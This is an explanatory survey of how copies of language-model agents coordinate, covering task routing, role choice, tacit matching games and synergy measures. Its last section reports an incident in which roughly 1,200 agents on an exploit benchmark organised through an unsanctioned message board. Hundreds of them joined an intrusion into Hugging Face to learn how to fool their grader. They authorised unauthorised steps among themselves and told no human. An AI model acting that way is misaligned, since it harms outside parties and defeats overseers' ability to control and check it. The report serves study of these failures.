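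They may also make attribution easier by reducing conflicts. In one run of the older system, 1,173 agents worked on the same file, and their changes conflicted 7,771 times in under two hours. When the new system ran with the same model, the file with the most conflicts had 47 in four hours.

### Routing by a local rule

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DEALS*, leave the allocation to a formula. Each agent knows its own backlog B, which is the number of tasks of a given type that are waiting or in progress, and its success rate q on that type. It knows the same figures for its neighbours. When agent i has a task, it calculates a score for passing it to each neighbour j:

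Bᵢ − Bⱼ + V(qⱼ − qᵢ)

The number V sets how much skill counts compared with workload. If the highest score is above 1, agent i forwards the task to the neighbour with that score. Otherwise, agent i does the task itself.

Suppose agent 1 has eight tasks and a success rate of 0.6, agent 2 has five tasks and a rate of 0.7, and agent 3 has two tasks and a rate of 0.4. If V, the weight on the difference in success rates, is 20, agent 2 scores 3 + 2 = 5 and agent 3 scores 6 − 4 = 2, so agent 2 gets the task. If V is 0, only the backlog matters, and agent 3 gets the task because it scores 6 and agent 2 scores 3.

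Huang and colleagues trace how a team of three copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, works out which of four films is most similar to a group that includes *Pulp Fiction*. Agent 2 receives the question, describes the films in the group, and puts the unfinished question back in its queue. The formula then sends the question and the descriptions to agent 3, which compares the four options and correctly chooses *The Fugitive*.

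An auditor can recompute each routing decision if the harness stored the backlogs, which change constantly. The success rates are fixed after a warm-up phase, but they measure skill only roughly, because every agent that worked on a task during the warm-up gets full credit for a right answer and full blame for a wrong one. If agent 3 had chosen the wrong film in that phase, agent 2's rate would have dropped too, even though its descriptions were good.

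The researchers tested teams of copies and teams of different models. In a team of one Qwen, one Mistral and one Llama model, the three agents finished almost equal numbers of the 140 maths problems when V = 0, and the team got 44% right. When V = 80, Qwen finished 138 of the problems and the team got 74% right. In a team of three Qwen copies, accuracy stayed between about 69% and 73% for every value of V. A team of five copies got 68.6% at each of the three values of V tested, and a team of seven got 70.7%, 70.7% and 72.1%.

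Copies have similar success rates, so V multiplies only small differences. Which copy gets a task then depends mostly on the queues, and so partly on where earlier tasks happened to arrive. Each copy builds up its own memory of problems it has solved, which could have made the copies specialise as the simulated insects did. Any resulting differences in skill were probably small, because giving skill more weight produced no clear gain.

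### Roles that agents choose themselves

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) tested whether agents do better when nobody assigns their roles. She reports over 25,000 task runs with eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents, although her breakdown adds up to about 20,810. She tried eight protocols, or sets of rules for coordination, and published detailed results for four. A separate model gave each solution a score between 0.25 and 1 based on its accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness.

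| Protocol | How agents get their roles | Score, 8 copies of GPT-4.1-mini | Score, 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns all the roles, and the others work in parallel | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Agents take turns in a fixed order; each reads the finished work so far, then picks a role or sits out | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | All agents announce a role, read the other announcements and then decide | 0.510 | – |
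| Shared | All agents choose at once, knowing only who did what on earlier tasks | 0.503 | – |

Dochkina's two headline figures, 44% and 14%, come from different experiments. With GPT-4.1-mini, Sequential scored 44% higher than Shared (0.724 against 0.503). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sequential scored 14% higher than Coordinator (0.875 against 0.767) on tasks with several phases, such as planning an overhaul of a company's network security. She also writes that the choice of protocol explains 44% of the variation in quality, but the figure is a difference between two average scores, not a share of the variation.

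The results support the title's advice to drop the hierarchy only for the Sequential protocol. Coordinator scored 27% higher than Shared, the protocol that gave agents the most freedom. Agents in Shared often duplicated each other's roles because they couldn't see what the others were choosing.

Dochkina concludes from a test with eight agents that weaker models can't organise themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when its copies chose their own roles and 0.574 when the roles were fixed. GLM-5, an open Chinese model, scored 0.519 with chosen roles and 0.574 with fixed ones. She suggests that GLM-5 is worse at judging its own competence, since its copies sat out only 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.6% for Claude. Elsewhere, however, she writes that weak models sit out too often.

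GLM-5 is also the only model for which she reports this reversal, and even GLM-5 did 12% better under Sequential than under Coordinator. It could apparently organise itself when each copy first read the others' finished work. Gemini-3-flash did far worse than the other models in another experiment, but its agents had fixed roles there, so the result is weak evidence about self-organisation.

The Sequential protocol is fairly easy to audit. An auditor who has the outputs and their order can tell what the ninth agent could see when it chose its role, but would still need to know who set the order, as with the robot auctions. Role names help less, because teams of eight agents invented 5,006 of them and rarely settled into fixed positions. An agent that sits out leaves no work to examine, so an auditor can learn its reason only if the agent wrote it down.

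All the tasks were artificial, and language models did all the grading. Dochkina acknowledges that these models may be biased, for example toward long answers, and plans to have human graders check a sample.

### Why the experiment and the engineers disagree

Dochkina and Cursor compared different things, which helps explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Cursor's equal agents all worked at the same time on files that kept changing. That setup is closer to Dochkina's Shared protocol, which performed worst of her four, than to her Sequential protocol. Her Sequential agents never compete for a task, because each waits its turn and reads work that is already finished. Cursor couldn't easily have done the same, because hundreds of agents taking turns would have been very slow.

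The hierarchies also differed. Dochkina's coordinator assigns all the roles once, before work begins, while Cursor's planners receive notes from the workers and keep changing the plan. Both findings could therefore be true, since Dochkina showed that taking turns can beat a one-off plan, and Cursor found that a constantly revised plan can beat a free-for-all.

The kind of work probably matters as well. In Dochkina's tasks, agents add to an answer that a judge reads once. In Cursor's browser project, thousands of pieces of code had to work together for a week, and an agent that avoided the hard parts left them for everyone else. Carlini's flat team did well on separate tests but got stuck on the kernel, which suggests that agents of equal rank need work that splits into independent pieces.

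Cursor's locking method may also have caused some of its trouble. Carlini's copies locked one task at a time, so two copies collided only if they wanted the same task. Cursor's agents had to lock the file that listed everybody's work, so one slow agent could hold up all the others. Nobody has yet run these designs on the same project with the same model, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

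### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a much larger team. In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 agents, all running on an internal OpenAI model, proved in about 88 hours that the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that the proof-checking program Lean could verify.

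OpenAI's researchers made the largest divisions of the work. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it doesn't. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the researchers moved agents from other problems to this one and gave them that result. Later the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and wrote new prompts based on those ideas. The successful group received this kind of guidance. OpenAI doesn't explain how the 10,000 agents divided the work among themselves.

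The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. A person who read one every ten seconds would need 7,500 hours, or almost four years of full-time work, and would probably still miss most of the reasoning. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or some 48,000 for every message, so they probably never sent most of what they wrote to another agent. OpenAI also moved the agents to a further trained version of the model partway through, so an auditor would need to know which version made each decision before trying to reproduce it.

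Lean can check a proof no matter how the agents divided the work, but people may still want to know where the ideas came from. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* covers a dispute between OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, partly using OpenAI's models. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to the pair's work. OpenAI denies that either saw it before publication, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. A complete record of what every agent read could settle whether an agent saw the work, but it wouldn't show what the model had learned in training.

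### True copies and mixed teams

Not all of these systems consist of copies of one model:

| System | Models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's research feature | Mixed, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents |
| Kimi's agent swarm | A trained orchestrator with subagents that stayed fixed during its training |
| Carlini's compiler | True copies of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Cursor's browser | Mixed, with different models for different roles |
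| Cursor's database | One model in two runs, and separate planner and worker models in two others |
| Dochkina's protocols | True copies in each team she compared |
| DEALS | True copies in some teams and mixed models in others |
| OpenAI's mathematics run | Copies of one internal model, which OpenAI updated partway through |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, in which the mixed team did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's own test. That comparison can't show whether a team of Opus 4 copies would have done as well.

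Cursor's database project compares single-model and mixed-model teams more directly. Agents had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without seeing the original code or the tests. In the newer system, every team eventually passed all the tests, but a team that used GPT-5.5 throughout cost $10,565, while one with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339. The saving doesn't show that mixing models is better in itself, because the models also differed in price.

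In a mixed team, one model plans and another carries out the tasks because the models differ in ability and price. The Composer workers are still copies of each other, so these differences don't explain why one worker got a task and another didn't. Mixing models may help more with review. Cursor's engineers tried reviewers that ran on different models or saw different parts of a worker's transcript, and found that no single kind caught everything. Lin suspects that combining them did much to keep the quality high, but he doesn't report how many faults each kind caught.

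## Do copies coordinate without being told to?

Most of the agents in the last section could read each other's messages, files or finished work. Researchers have also tested copies of a model that can't exchange anything. These copies are very good at making the same choice. Unless something distinguishes them, they are much worse at making different choices, which they need to do to divide up work.

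### Choosing alike and choosing differently

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a letter. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others were told they would be rewarded for matching an unseen partner, or for differing from one. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

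| Instruction | Two copies of one model | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 14% |
| Match your partner | 72% | 31% |
| Differ from your partner | 27% | 4% |

The first row shows how alike the copies' answers are when they have no reason to match. Common training can explain that figure, but it can't alone explain why the figure rises and falls with the instruction. The share of answers that were 1 rose from 5.8% when the models could name any positive number to 78.8% when they had to match, because the copies were choosing an answer that a partner would likely choose too.

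Copies of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, made the same choice 93% of the time when they were supposed to differ. Two players who each pick a letter at random would match only once in 26 tries on average. More random sampling made the models better at differing but worse at matching, and no setting made them as good at differing as people.

Copies can agree on quite arbitrary choices. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) found that models are often as good as people at matching each other's choices, but rely heavily on cues such as the order of the options. More reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list.

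Newer models coordinate better in pairs. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model play single-round games, knowing only that the other players ran on the same model. A score of 0 matched the worst stable result for identical players, meaning one where no player could gain by changing its choice alone, and 1 matched the best joint result. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in nearly all the two-player games. Several smaller open models scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions. When teams of two or three copies played each other with three possible actions, nearly all the open models scored below 0 in nearly every kind of game. The researchers left the two stronger models out of the team games because of the cost.

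Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, who named the symmetry trap, worked out how well copies can do by chance. If N copies choose independently among K tasks with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different tasks is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

If three copies with the same preferences each choose one of the four parts of the login job independently, the chance that they all choose different parts is at most 3/4 × 2/4, or 37.5%. They reach this limit only if they have no favourite part.

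Giving copies different labels isn't enough to make them coordinate. Yuan and colleagues called one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" and had them divide up eight coloured balls. Without random sampling, the pair never finished, because the labels didn't determine which balls each copy should take. The researchers then had each copy use the scene to work out a division for the whole team and take the part that matched its role. Across their tests, teams that reasoned this way succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for teams whose members tried to predict each other's moves.

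Copies may also write programs to play games for them. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a hinting game in which a model's convention was consistent but arbitrary, so an independently written program was unlikely to share it. According to *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), programs written by newer coding agents can adapt to each other during play, so the earlier failures may be going out of date.

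### A game that punishes identical guesses

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests whether copies develop complementary roles over time. In each group, ten copies of GPT-4.1 guess whole numbers from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. No copy knows how many others there are or what they guessed. After each round, the copies learn only whether the total was "too high" or "too low".

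Suppose ten copies must make guesses that add up to 203. If every copy uses the usual strategy of halving the remaining range, they all guess 25, then 12, 18, 21, 19 and 20. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the copies learn that 20 is too low and 21 too high, but can't reach 203. They would win if three guessed 21 and seven guessed 20, but the instructions don't specify which three should guess 21.

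Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions, all with instructions that recommended halving. The plain condition added nothing else. In the persona condition, each copy also received a persona, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. In the third condition, copies with personas also had to think about what the others might guess.

The paper's summary of this third instruction omits that the full prompt also asks each copy to consider whether others are guessing high or low and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". The prompt therefore asked for complementary guesses in this condition, although the copies still had to decide for themselves which of them would guess high and which would guess low.

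### Information that only the group has

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that a group holds jointly and no member holds alone. As a simple example, let Y be whether two fair coins show different sides, a relation known as exclusive-or.

| Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | No |
| Heads | Tails | Yes |
| Tails | Heads | Yes |
| Tails | Tails | No |

Somebody who sees only one of the two coins still has an even chance of guessing Y, so neither coin alone carries any information about Y. Somebody who sees both coins knows Y for certain and has gained one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

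Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain how to split such information into parts. If I(X; Y) is the information that X carries about Y, then for two sources

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source. The equations leave one part undetermined, so researchers have to add a rule. A common one sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). For the coins, the redundant and unique parts are all 0, which leaves 1 bit of synergy.

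If the coins are glued together so that they always land alike, and Y is the side they show, each coin gives 1 bit about Y and the pair still gives only 1, so all the information is redundant. Riedl and Rosas say the same of cloned parts in any system. Copies of a model can have synergy only if they behave differently, which they can do even with identical weights.

One of Riedl's measures applies this idea to successive rounds:

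S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round t, the sum of the copies' guesses minus the target, and Xₖ,ₜ is copy k's guess minus an equal share of the target. S is the information Vₜ gives about the next round's group error, minus the sum of the information each Xₖ,ₜ gives about that error. A positive S means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the copies' guesses do when taken separately.

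Riedl sorted every value into "high" or "low", so no term can exceed 1 bit. If ten copies moved in lockstep and each perfectly predicted the group's next error, S would be 1 − 10 = −9. The formula counts the overlapping information ten times, so it can miss synergy in a group whose members also have much in common. Another measure, which Riedl calls emergence capacity, does not use the group's error. It takes two copies at a time and calculates how much information about their next guesses comes only from combining their current ones.

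Short series of guesses can show synergy by chance, so Riedl compared the results with scrambled data. Swapping guesses between copies within a round keeps the group's total but destroys any lasting roles. Rearranging the rounds breaks the links between what the copies do at different times. Riedl also subtracted the behaviour of simulated players that halve the range and can't adapt to anyone.

### What Riedl found

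The groups won about equally often in all three conditions. By the formula above, about 3.5% of groups had a result significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. But when Riedl combined the results of all the groups, the probability of seeing evidence this strong without any synergy (the p-value) was below 10⁻¹⁶. The measure may therefore detect synergy across hundreds of groups, but an auditor couldn't use it to prove that a particular group had coordinated.

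The pairwise measure gives a less clear result, because which groups look synergistic depends partly on how the researcher prepares the data. On this measure, 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and only 18% of groups that had to think about others showed significant synergy. When the data were divided into three levels instead of two, and the mechanical players' behaviour was subtracted, only the last of these conditions passed the test.

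Other evidence for roles is stronger. Copies with personas more often differed consistently from their teammates, for instance by always guessing lower, and this happened most often when they also had to think about the others. The particular personas in a group didn't matter. Riedl suggests that small differences between the personas grew into stable roles as the copies reacted to the same feedback, much as changing thresholds made the simulated insects specialise. Sets of three copies reliably carried information about the group's next error only in the third condition.

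Riedl's main result is that redundancy and synergy together predicted success (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), while neither did alone. He interprets redundancy as alignment on a shared goal and synergy as complementary roles. Each unit of redundancy made the effect of synergy on the odds of winning about 27% larger (e^0.24 ≈ 1.27), and vice versa. A group overshoots if everyone moves in the right direction by the same amount, and it wanders if its members' guesses vary without a common direction.

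Riedl measured both over the first ten rounds, because losing groups play for longer and have more time to develop patterns. But he randomly assigned the prompts, not the amount of synergy, so groups that found the game easier for another reason might also have shown more of both. A separate test of whether the third prompt raised success by increasing synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053), and all the evidence comes from one game.

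The results with other models suggest that giving copies different personas helps more than telling them to think about each other. Groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash won 60% of plain games, 75% with personas and 71% with the added instruction to think about the others. For Qwen3, a reasoning model, the figures were 51%, 71% and 58%. Qwen3 copies sometimes reasoned in circles about what the others might be doing, until Riedl added a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

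Riedl and Rosas now propose that researchers call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. This would make it possible to refute loose claims that a system is "more than the sum of its parts". The result still depends on what the researcher counts as a part, the time interval and the rule for redundancy, and some of the principles behind competing rules are incompatible. The full calculation is also impractical for six or more sources, so researchers have to examine a group of ten in pairs or triples.

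Agents could pass the test without cooperating. The two coins landed independently, yet they have a full bit of synergy about whether they match. Synergy shows only that an observer needs both parts to predict something, so showing that the parts adjusted to each other requires other evidence.

### How groups settle on a convention

Copies can also reach an agreement that none of them started with. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes an experiment by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in which a program repeatedly paired up 24 copies at random. Each copy picked one of ten names, gaining 100 points if the two matched and losing 50 if they didn't. A copy saw only its own last five rounds. Each group converged on a single name, which varied from run to run. Some names won more often than others, even when individual copies had no preference for them.

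*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) proposes a more mundane explanation. The program made a copy keep the last name that had matched, which favours that name in later rounds. The models may also have learned the game in training. When Barrie and Törnberg showed the instructions to 14 models, most identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match was to repeat the matching name.

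Flint Ashery and colleagues point out in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that this move would have prevented a common convention, because different pairs would have stuck to different names. The models also assumed that they had one partner throughout, so they weren't carrying out a plan for the whole group. A small minority of agents that always used another name could overturn an established convention, which wouldn't happen if the copies were following a script.

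The reply is convincing about which name the copies settle on, since they could not have learned that from a textbook. Training may still explain why they try to match at all, and for some models it seems to explain nearly everything. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that for five models the copies matched in all of the first twenty meetings, always on the first of ten names, so they agreed before they had any common history.

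Group size also affects which convention the copies settle on. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) studied choices between two words, using simulated agents for the larger groups. Anagnou and Salge report that above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. An auditor could explain the convention of a group above the threshold from the model's preferences and how the copies influence each other, but for a smaller group she would also need the history of which copies interacted.

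### Specialising in a simulated village

Conventions require agents to do the same thing, but Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, studied how agents come to do different work. Over 30 rounds, 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 produced three kinds of goods. Twelve were split between two clans, and six had no family. No agent had authority to assign work, yet a stable division of labour developed. The researchers scored how fixed this division had become, and the score reached 0.972 when the agents had balanced skills and 0.985 when skills differed between groups.

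The agents coordinated without a boss, but before each choice they made speeches and broadcast proposals for dividing the labour. The researchers had also given them clans and a fixed procedure for emotions and moral judgements. An auditor could learn a good deal from the proposals. Agents that made more of them gained more authority, which the researchers measured by how often others adopted an agent's proposals. This may be partly because there were more proposals to adopt. How much an agent communicated in other ways had no clear separate effect on its authority.

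The agents in such experiments also have little to gain by working against the group. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that conventions form easily even in very simple systems, and that language-model agents lack the conflicting interests that make human cooperation hard. A smooth division of labour in a simulated village is therefore weak evidence of how copies would behave if their instructions gave them conflicting goals.

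### Finding coordination that left no messages

If copies coordinate by choosing what the others are likely to choose, the message log is empty, but an auditor may still find traces by comparing runs. Suppose copies A and B sent no messages in 100 runs of the login job, yet in every run one changed the code and the other reviewed it. Each copy did the coding in 50 runs. If the auditor pairs A's choice in one run with B's choice in another, where neither could have influenced the other, the tasks differ only about half the time. Something within each run must have linked the copies' choices, such as a file both could read or an instruction that varied between runs.

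If A had done the coding in all 100 runs, pairs mixed from different runs would also have split the work every time. The copies would have needed no contact to do this, so the auditor should look for a constant difference between them, such as their numbers or instructions. Riedl's scrambled data rest on the same idea. The comparison also tests whether common training and similar prompts are enough to explain an agreement. They probably are if copies from separate runs agree as often as copies that worked together.

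The method needs many similar runs, but an accident may happen only once. Anagnou and Salge suggest using logs to rebuild the system's state at a given moment, then replaying it with the channels between agents cut to see whether the pattern persists. Repeated replays could show only how likely a division of work was. The auditor would also need to log more than the messages between agents. Riedl's copies influenced each other only through the words "too high" and "too low", which a log of those messages would have left out.

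She could also read the copies' written reasoning, but a copy that writes about its teammates may have made the choice it would have made anyway. Ballestero and colleagues found that telling a model it faced an identical copy greatly changed how it reasoned about its partner but hardly changed its answers. So although one of Riedl's copies wrote that it rounded its guess down because others might round up, this may not show coordination.

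This kind of coordination can matter outside the laboratory. Anagnou and Salge describe a simulated market in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with temporary price wars. The algorithms settled on different prices across 1,000 runs with identical settings. An investigator with one market's records could have seen that prices were high, but would have needed the market's history to explain why they settled at that level.

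## What happened when about 1,200 OpenAI agents organised themselves?

In the experiments in the last section, researchers chose the game and recorded every move. In July 2026, however, agents at OpenAI set up an organisation that nobody at the company had planned, and investigators had to work out afterwards what instructions the copies had given each other.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software using one specified flaw. It intended each agent to work alone, but some found a shared channel and used it as a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts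 AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them access to its records and published its own technical report on the same day as theirs.

About 95% of the agents in the intrusion were copies of one internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

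### A common goal

The agent that opened the board asked for help with an impossible task, because the flaw it had to exploit could not give it what it needed. The designers of ExploitGym had included such tasks by mistake. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

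The board therefore attracted agents that were stuck. Within hours they could produce answers without doing their tasks, but they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. A general method of fooling the grader would have helped them all, whatever their tasks, and most of the work on the board went into finding one. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about how the grader worked.

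The agents wrongly believed that the grader included the check, which they had read about in the published description of the test. OpenAI's version didn't include it, so they could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks. Hundreds of copies of one model spent days on a problem that did not exist, and adding more copies does little to correct this kind of shared error.

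### How one copy came to lead

About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent announced that it had exactly the same task as the agent that had started the board, and a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues call the newcomer PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI had them remove part of its name. The newcomer asked for the older agent's notes. The older agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841, reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and posted a file of its findings. After reading the file, the newcomer decided not to inspect some code that the older agent had already checked.

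The two agents had the same task and probably the same ability, so the difference in budget explains the handover. An auditor could find that difference in their messages and reasoning. She would also need the file to understand what the newcomer did next, because some of the newcomer's beliefs about the problem came from another copy's work.

PHASEONE[big] soon decided to delegate, reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts". It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. In one early message, it listed the parts of a problem it would take, suggested two other parts to the recipient and asked the recipient to avoid duplication. Unlike the computers in Smith's contract net, agents on the board could refuse an assignment without giving a reason, or ignore it.

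While it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent roughly 10% of the assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and had dropped to about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were coordinating the intrusion. These figures are uncertain because Wijk and colleagues had to compare counts from two different methods of identifying assignments.

PHASEONE[big]'s influence extended beyond its own messages, because agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. Even so, counting only direct assignments would understate how much of the group's work started with this one copy.

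### Recruiting copies to fail their own tasks

The longest chains of delegation involved experiments in which an agent gathered information for the group at the risk of failing its own task. PHASEONE[big] put a long-running agent in charge of such an experiment and told it to recruit others. The recruiter looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets, and a recruited agent could get help from several more. In one case, a dozen or more agents sent suggestions or files to a single volunteer.

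Recruiting agents with small budgets makes some sense, because they had less to lose. A formula like those in robotics could have made the same choice by counting the value of an agent's remaining time as the loss from an experiment. On the board, however, agents decided by persuasion. An agent called KAM1196A agreed to an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Its recruiter answered that KAM1196A's own task was already as good as lost, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should keep its commitment. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away the rest of its budget, but that fairness required it to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did.

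Another agent agreed to end its run early even though it had a very large budget left. It first objected that this would forfeit its chance of success, but other agents urged it to agree, and it concluded that its chance was probably close to zero anyway. An auditor who saw only the budgets would have expected this agent to be among the last to volunteer. The messages it received and its mistaken belief about the grader explain why it agreed.

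### HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP

With hundreds of agents using the same files and machines, the group developed a small set of commands. An agent posted HOLD to ask others to wait or to leave something alone. The owner of a shared file or project was the agent in charge of it, and others were supposed to ask before changing it. An agent could announce a plan and invite others to post VETO if they objected. STOP meant that agents should break off what they were doing, and GO meant that they should proceed. Wijk and colleagues counted about 3,800 coordination messages, but they searched only the beginning of each message, so they would have missed commands that appeared later in the text.

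Nobody had given any agent the authority to issue these commands. They worked when others chose to respect them. For example, one team shared a file that only its owner, agent B, was supposed to change. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule. It recalled that agent C had once waited for a while in a similar emergency and then acted, so it followed that precedent and announced a countdown. Nobody objected, and D restored the file. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over and said it would hold its own changes.

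The same convention was almost meaningless in another case. An agent proposed a riskier action and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it within about 40 seconds. Nobody replied, and it proceeded. To object, another agent would have had to read the proposal and write an answer in that time, so the silence is no evidence that the others agreed. This countdown and D's would look much the same in a log that recorded only "proposed, no veto, done". An auditor would also need to know how long the window was and which agents had read the proposal before it closed.

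Agents could also stop an action by vetoing it. One agent had ethical doubts about emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agents in this exchange were already using a computer they had broken into.

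OpenAI also reports that, during the intrusion, one agent asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared its next step, and others waited. Another agent complained that its requests for a pause had been useless because a peer ignored them. A third had stopped because it recognised that the next step was unauthorised. A peer then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the agent carried on, writing "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" The peer had no more right to authorise the step than the agent did.

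Agents also had trouble knowing who was giving orders, since anyone could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from the same agent as earlier messages signed with the same key, but not that the agent was entitled to give orders. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

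Some customs needed more than one attempt to catch on. An agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea, and the practice spread. The investigators found a transcript in which an agent looked into another's mailbox and then copied the idea. As with the naming experiments, the final convention doesn't show how it arose, but here the investigators could trace part of its history.

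### Why agents joined, and why nobody was told

Wijk and colleagues found that once the intrusion had picked up, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part. They had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour on 11 July, allowing several reasons per agent.

| Reason found in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
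| To find solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| To gain access or equipment that the group could use | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or the division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the software they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The numbers add up to 367, so agents had between three and four reasons each on average. Only a quarter mentioned an assignment or the division of labour, so orders from a few coordinators can't explain most of the joining. Agents with a common goal saw that others had found something promising, and many picked one of the active lines of work without much thought about whether it would help their own task. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. Ballestero and colleagues also found that what a copy writes about others may have little effect on what it chooses.

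Many agents recognised that the intrusion was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. A few refused to take part, but far more continued despite their doubts. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. One agent called for urgent containment of a leaked key, but posted the request on the message board.

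Training may partly explain this readiness to work together. OpenAI trains its models to delegate to other agents through an official tool. It concluded that some copies had carried this habit over to unofficial channels during training, which then reinforced it. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

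Two smaller studies support the idea that agents need little encouragement to communicate with each other. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), agents learned of a shared message board from a single configuration line. Of 35 agents that lacked a key for their task, 11 posted requests for it, the first after 62 seconds, and all 35 read other agents' posts. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents contacted others much more often when their instructions stated that they had been trained to collaborate. The researchers call this crude evidence because telling a model that it was trained to collaborate is different from training it to do so.

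### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI lists a series of signs that began two months before the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in a training run leave each other notes asking for a missing file | None reported |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The information does not reach the people who later lead the incident response |
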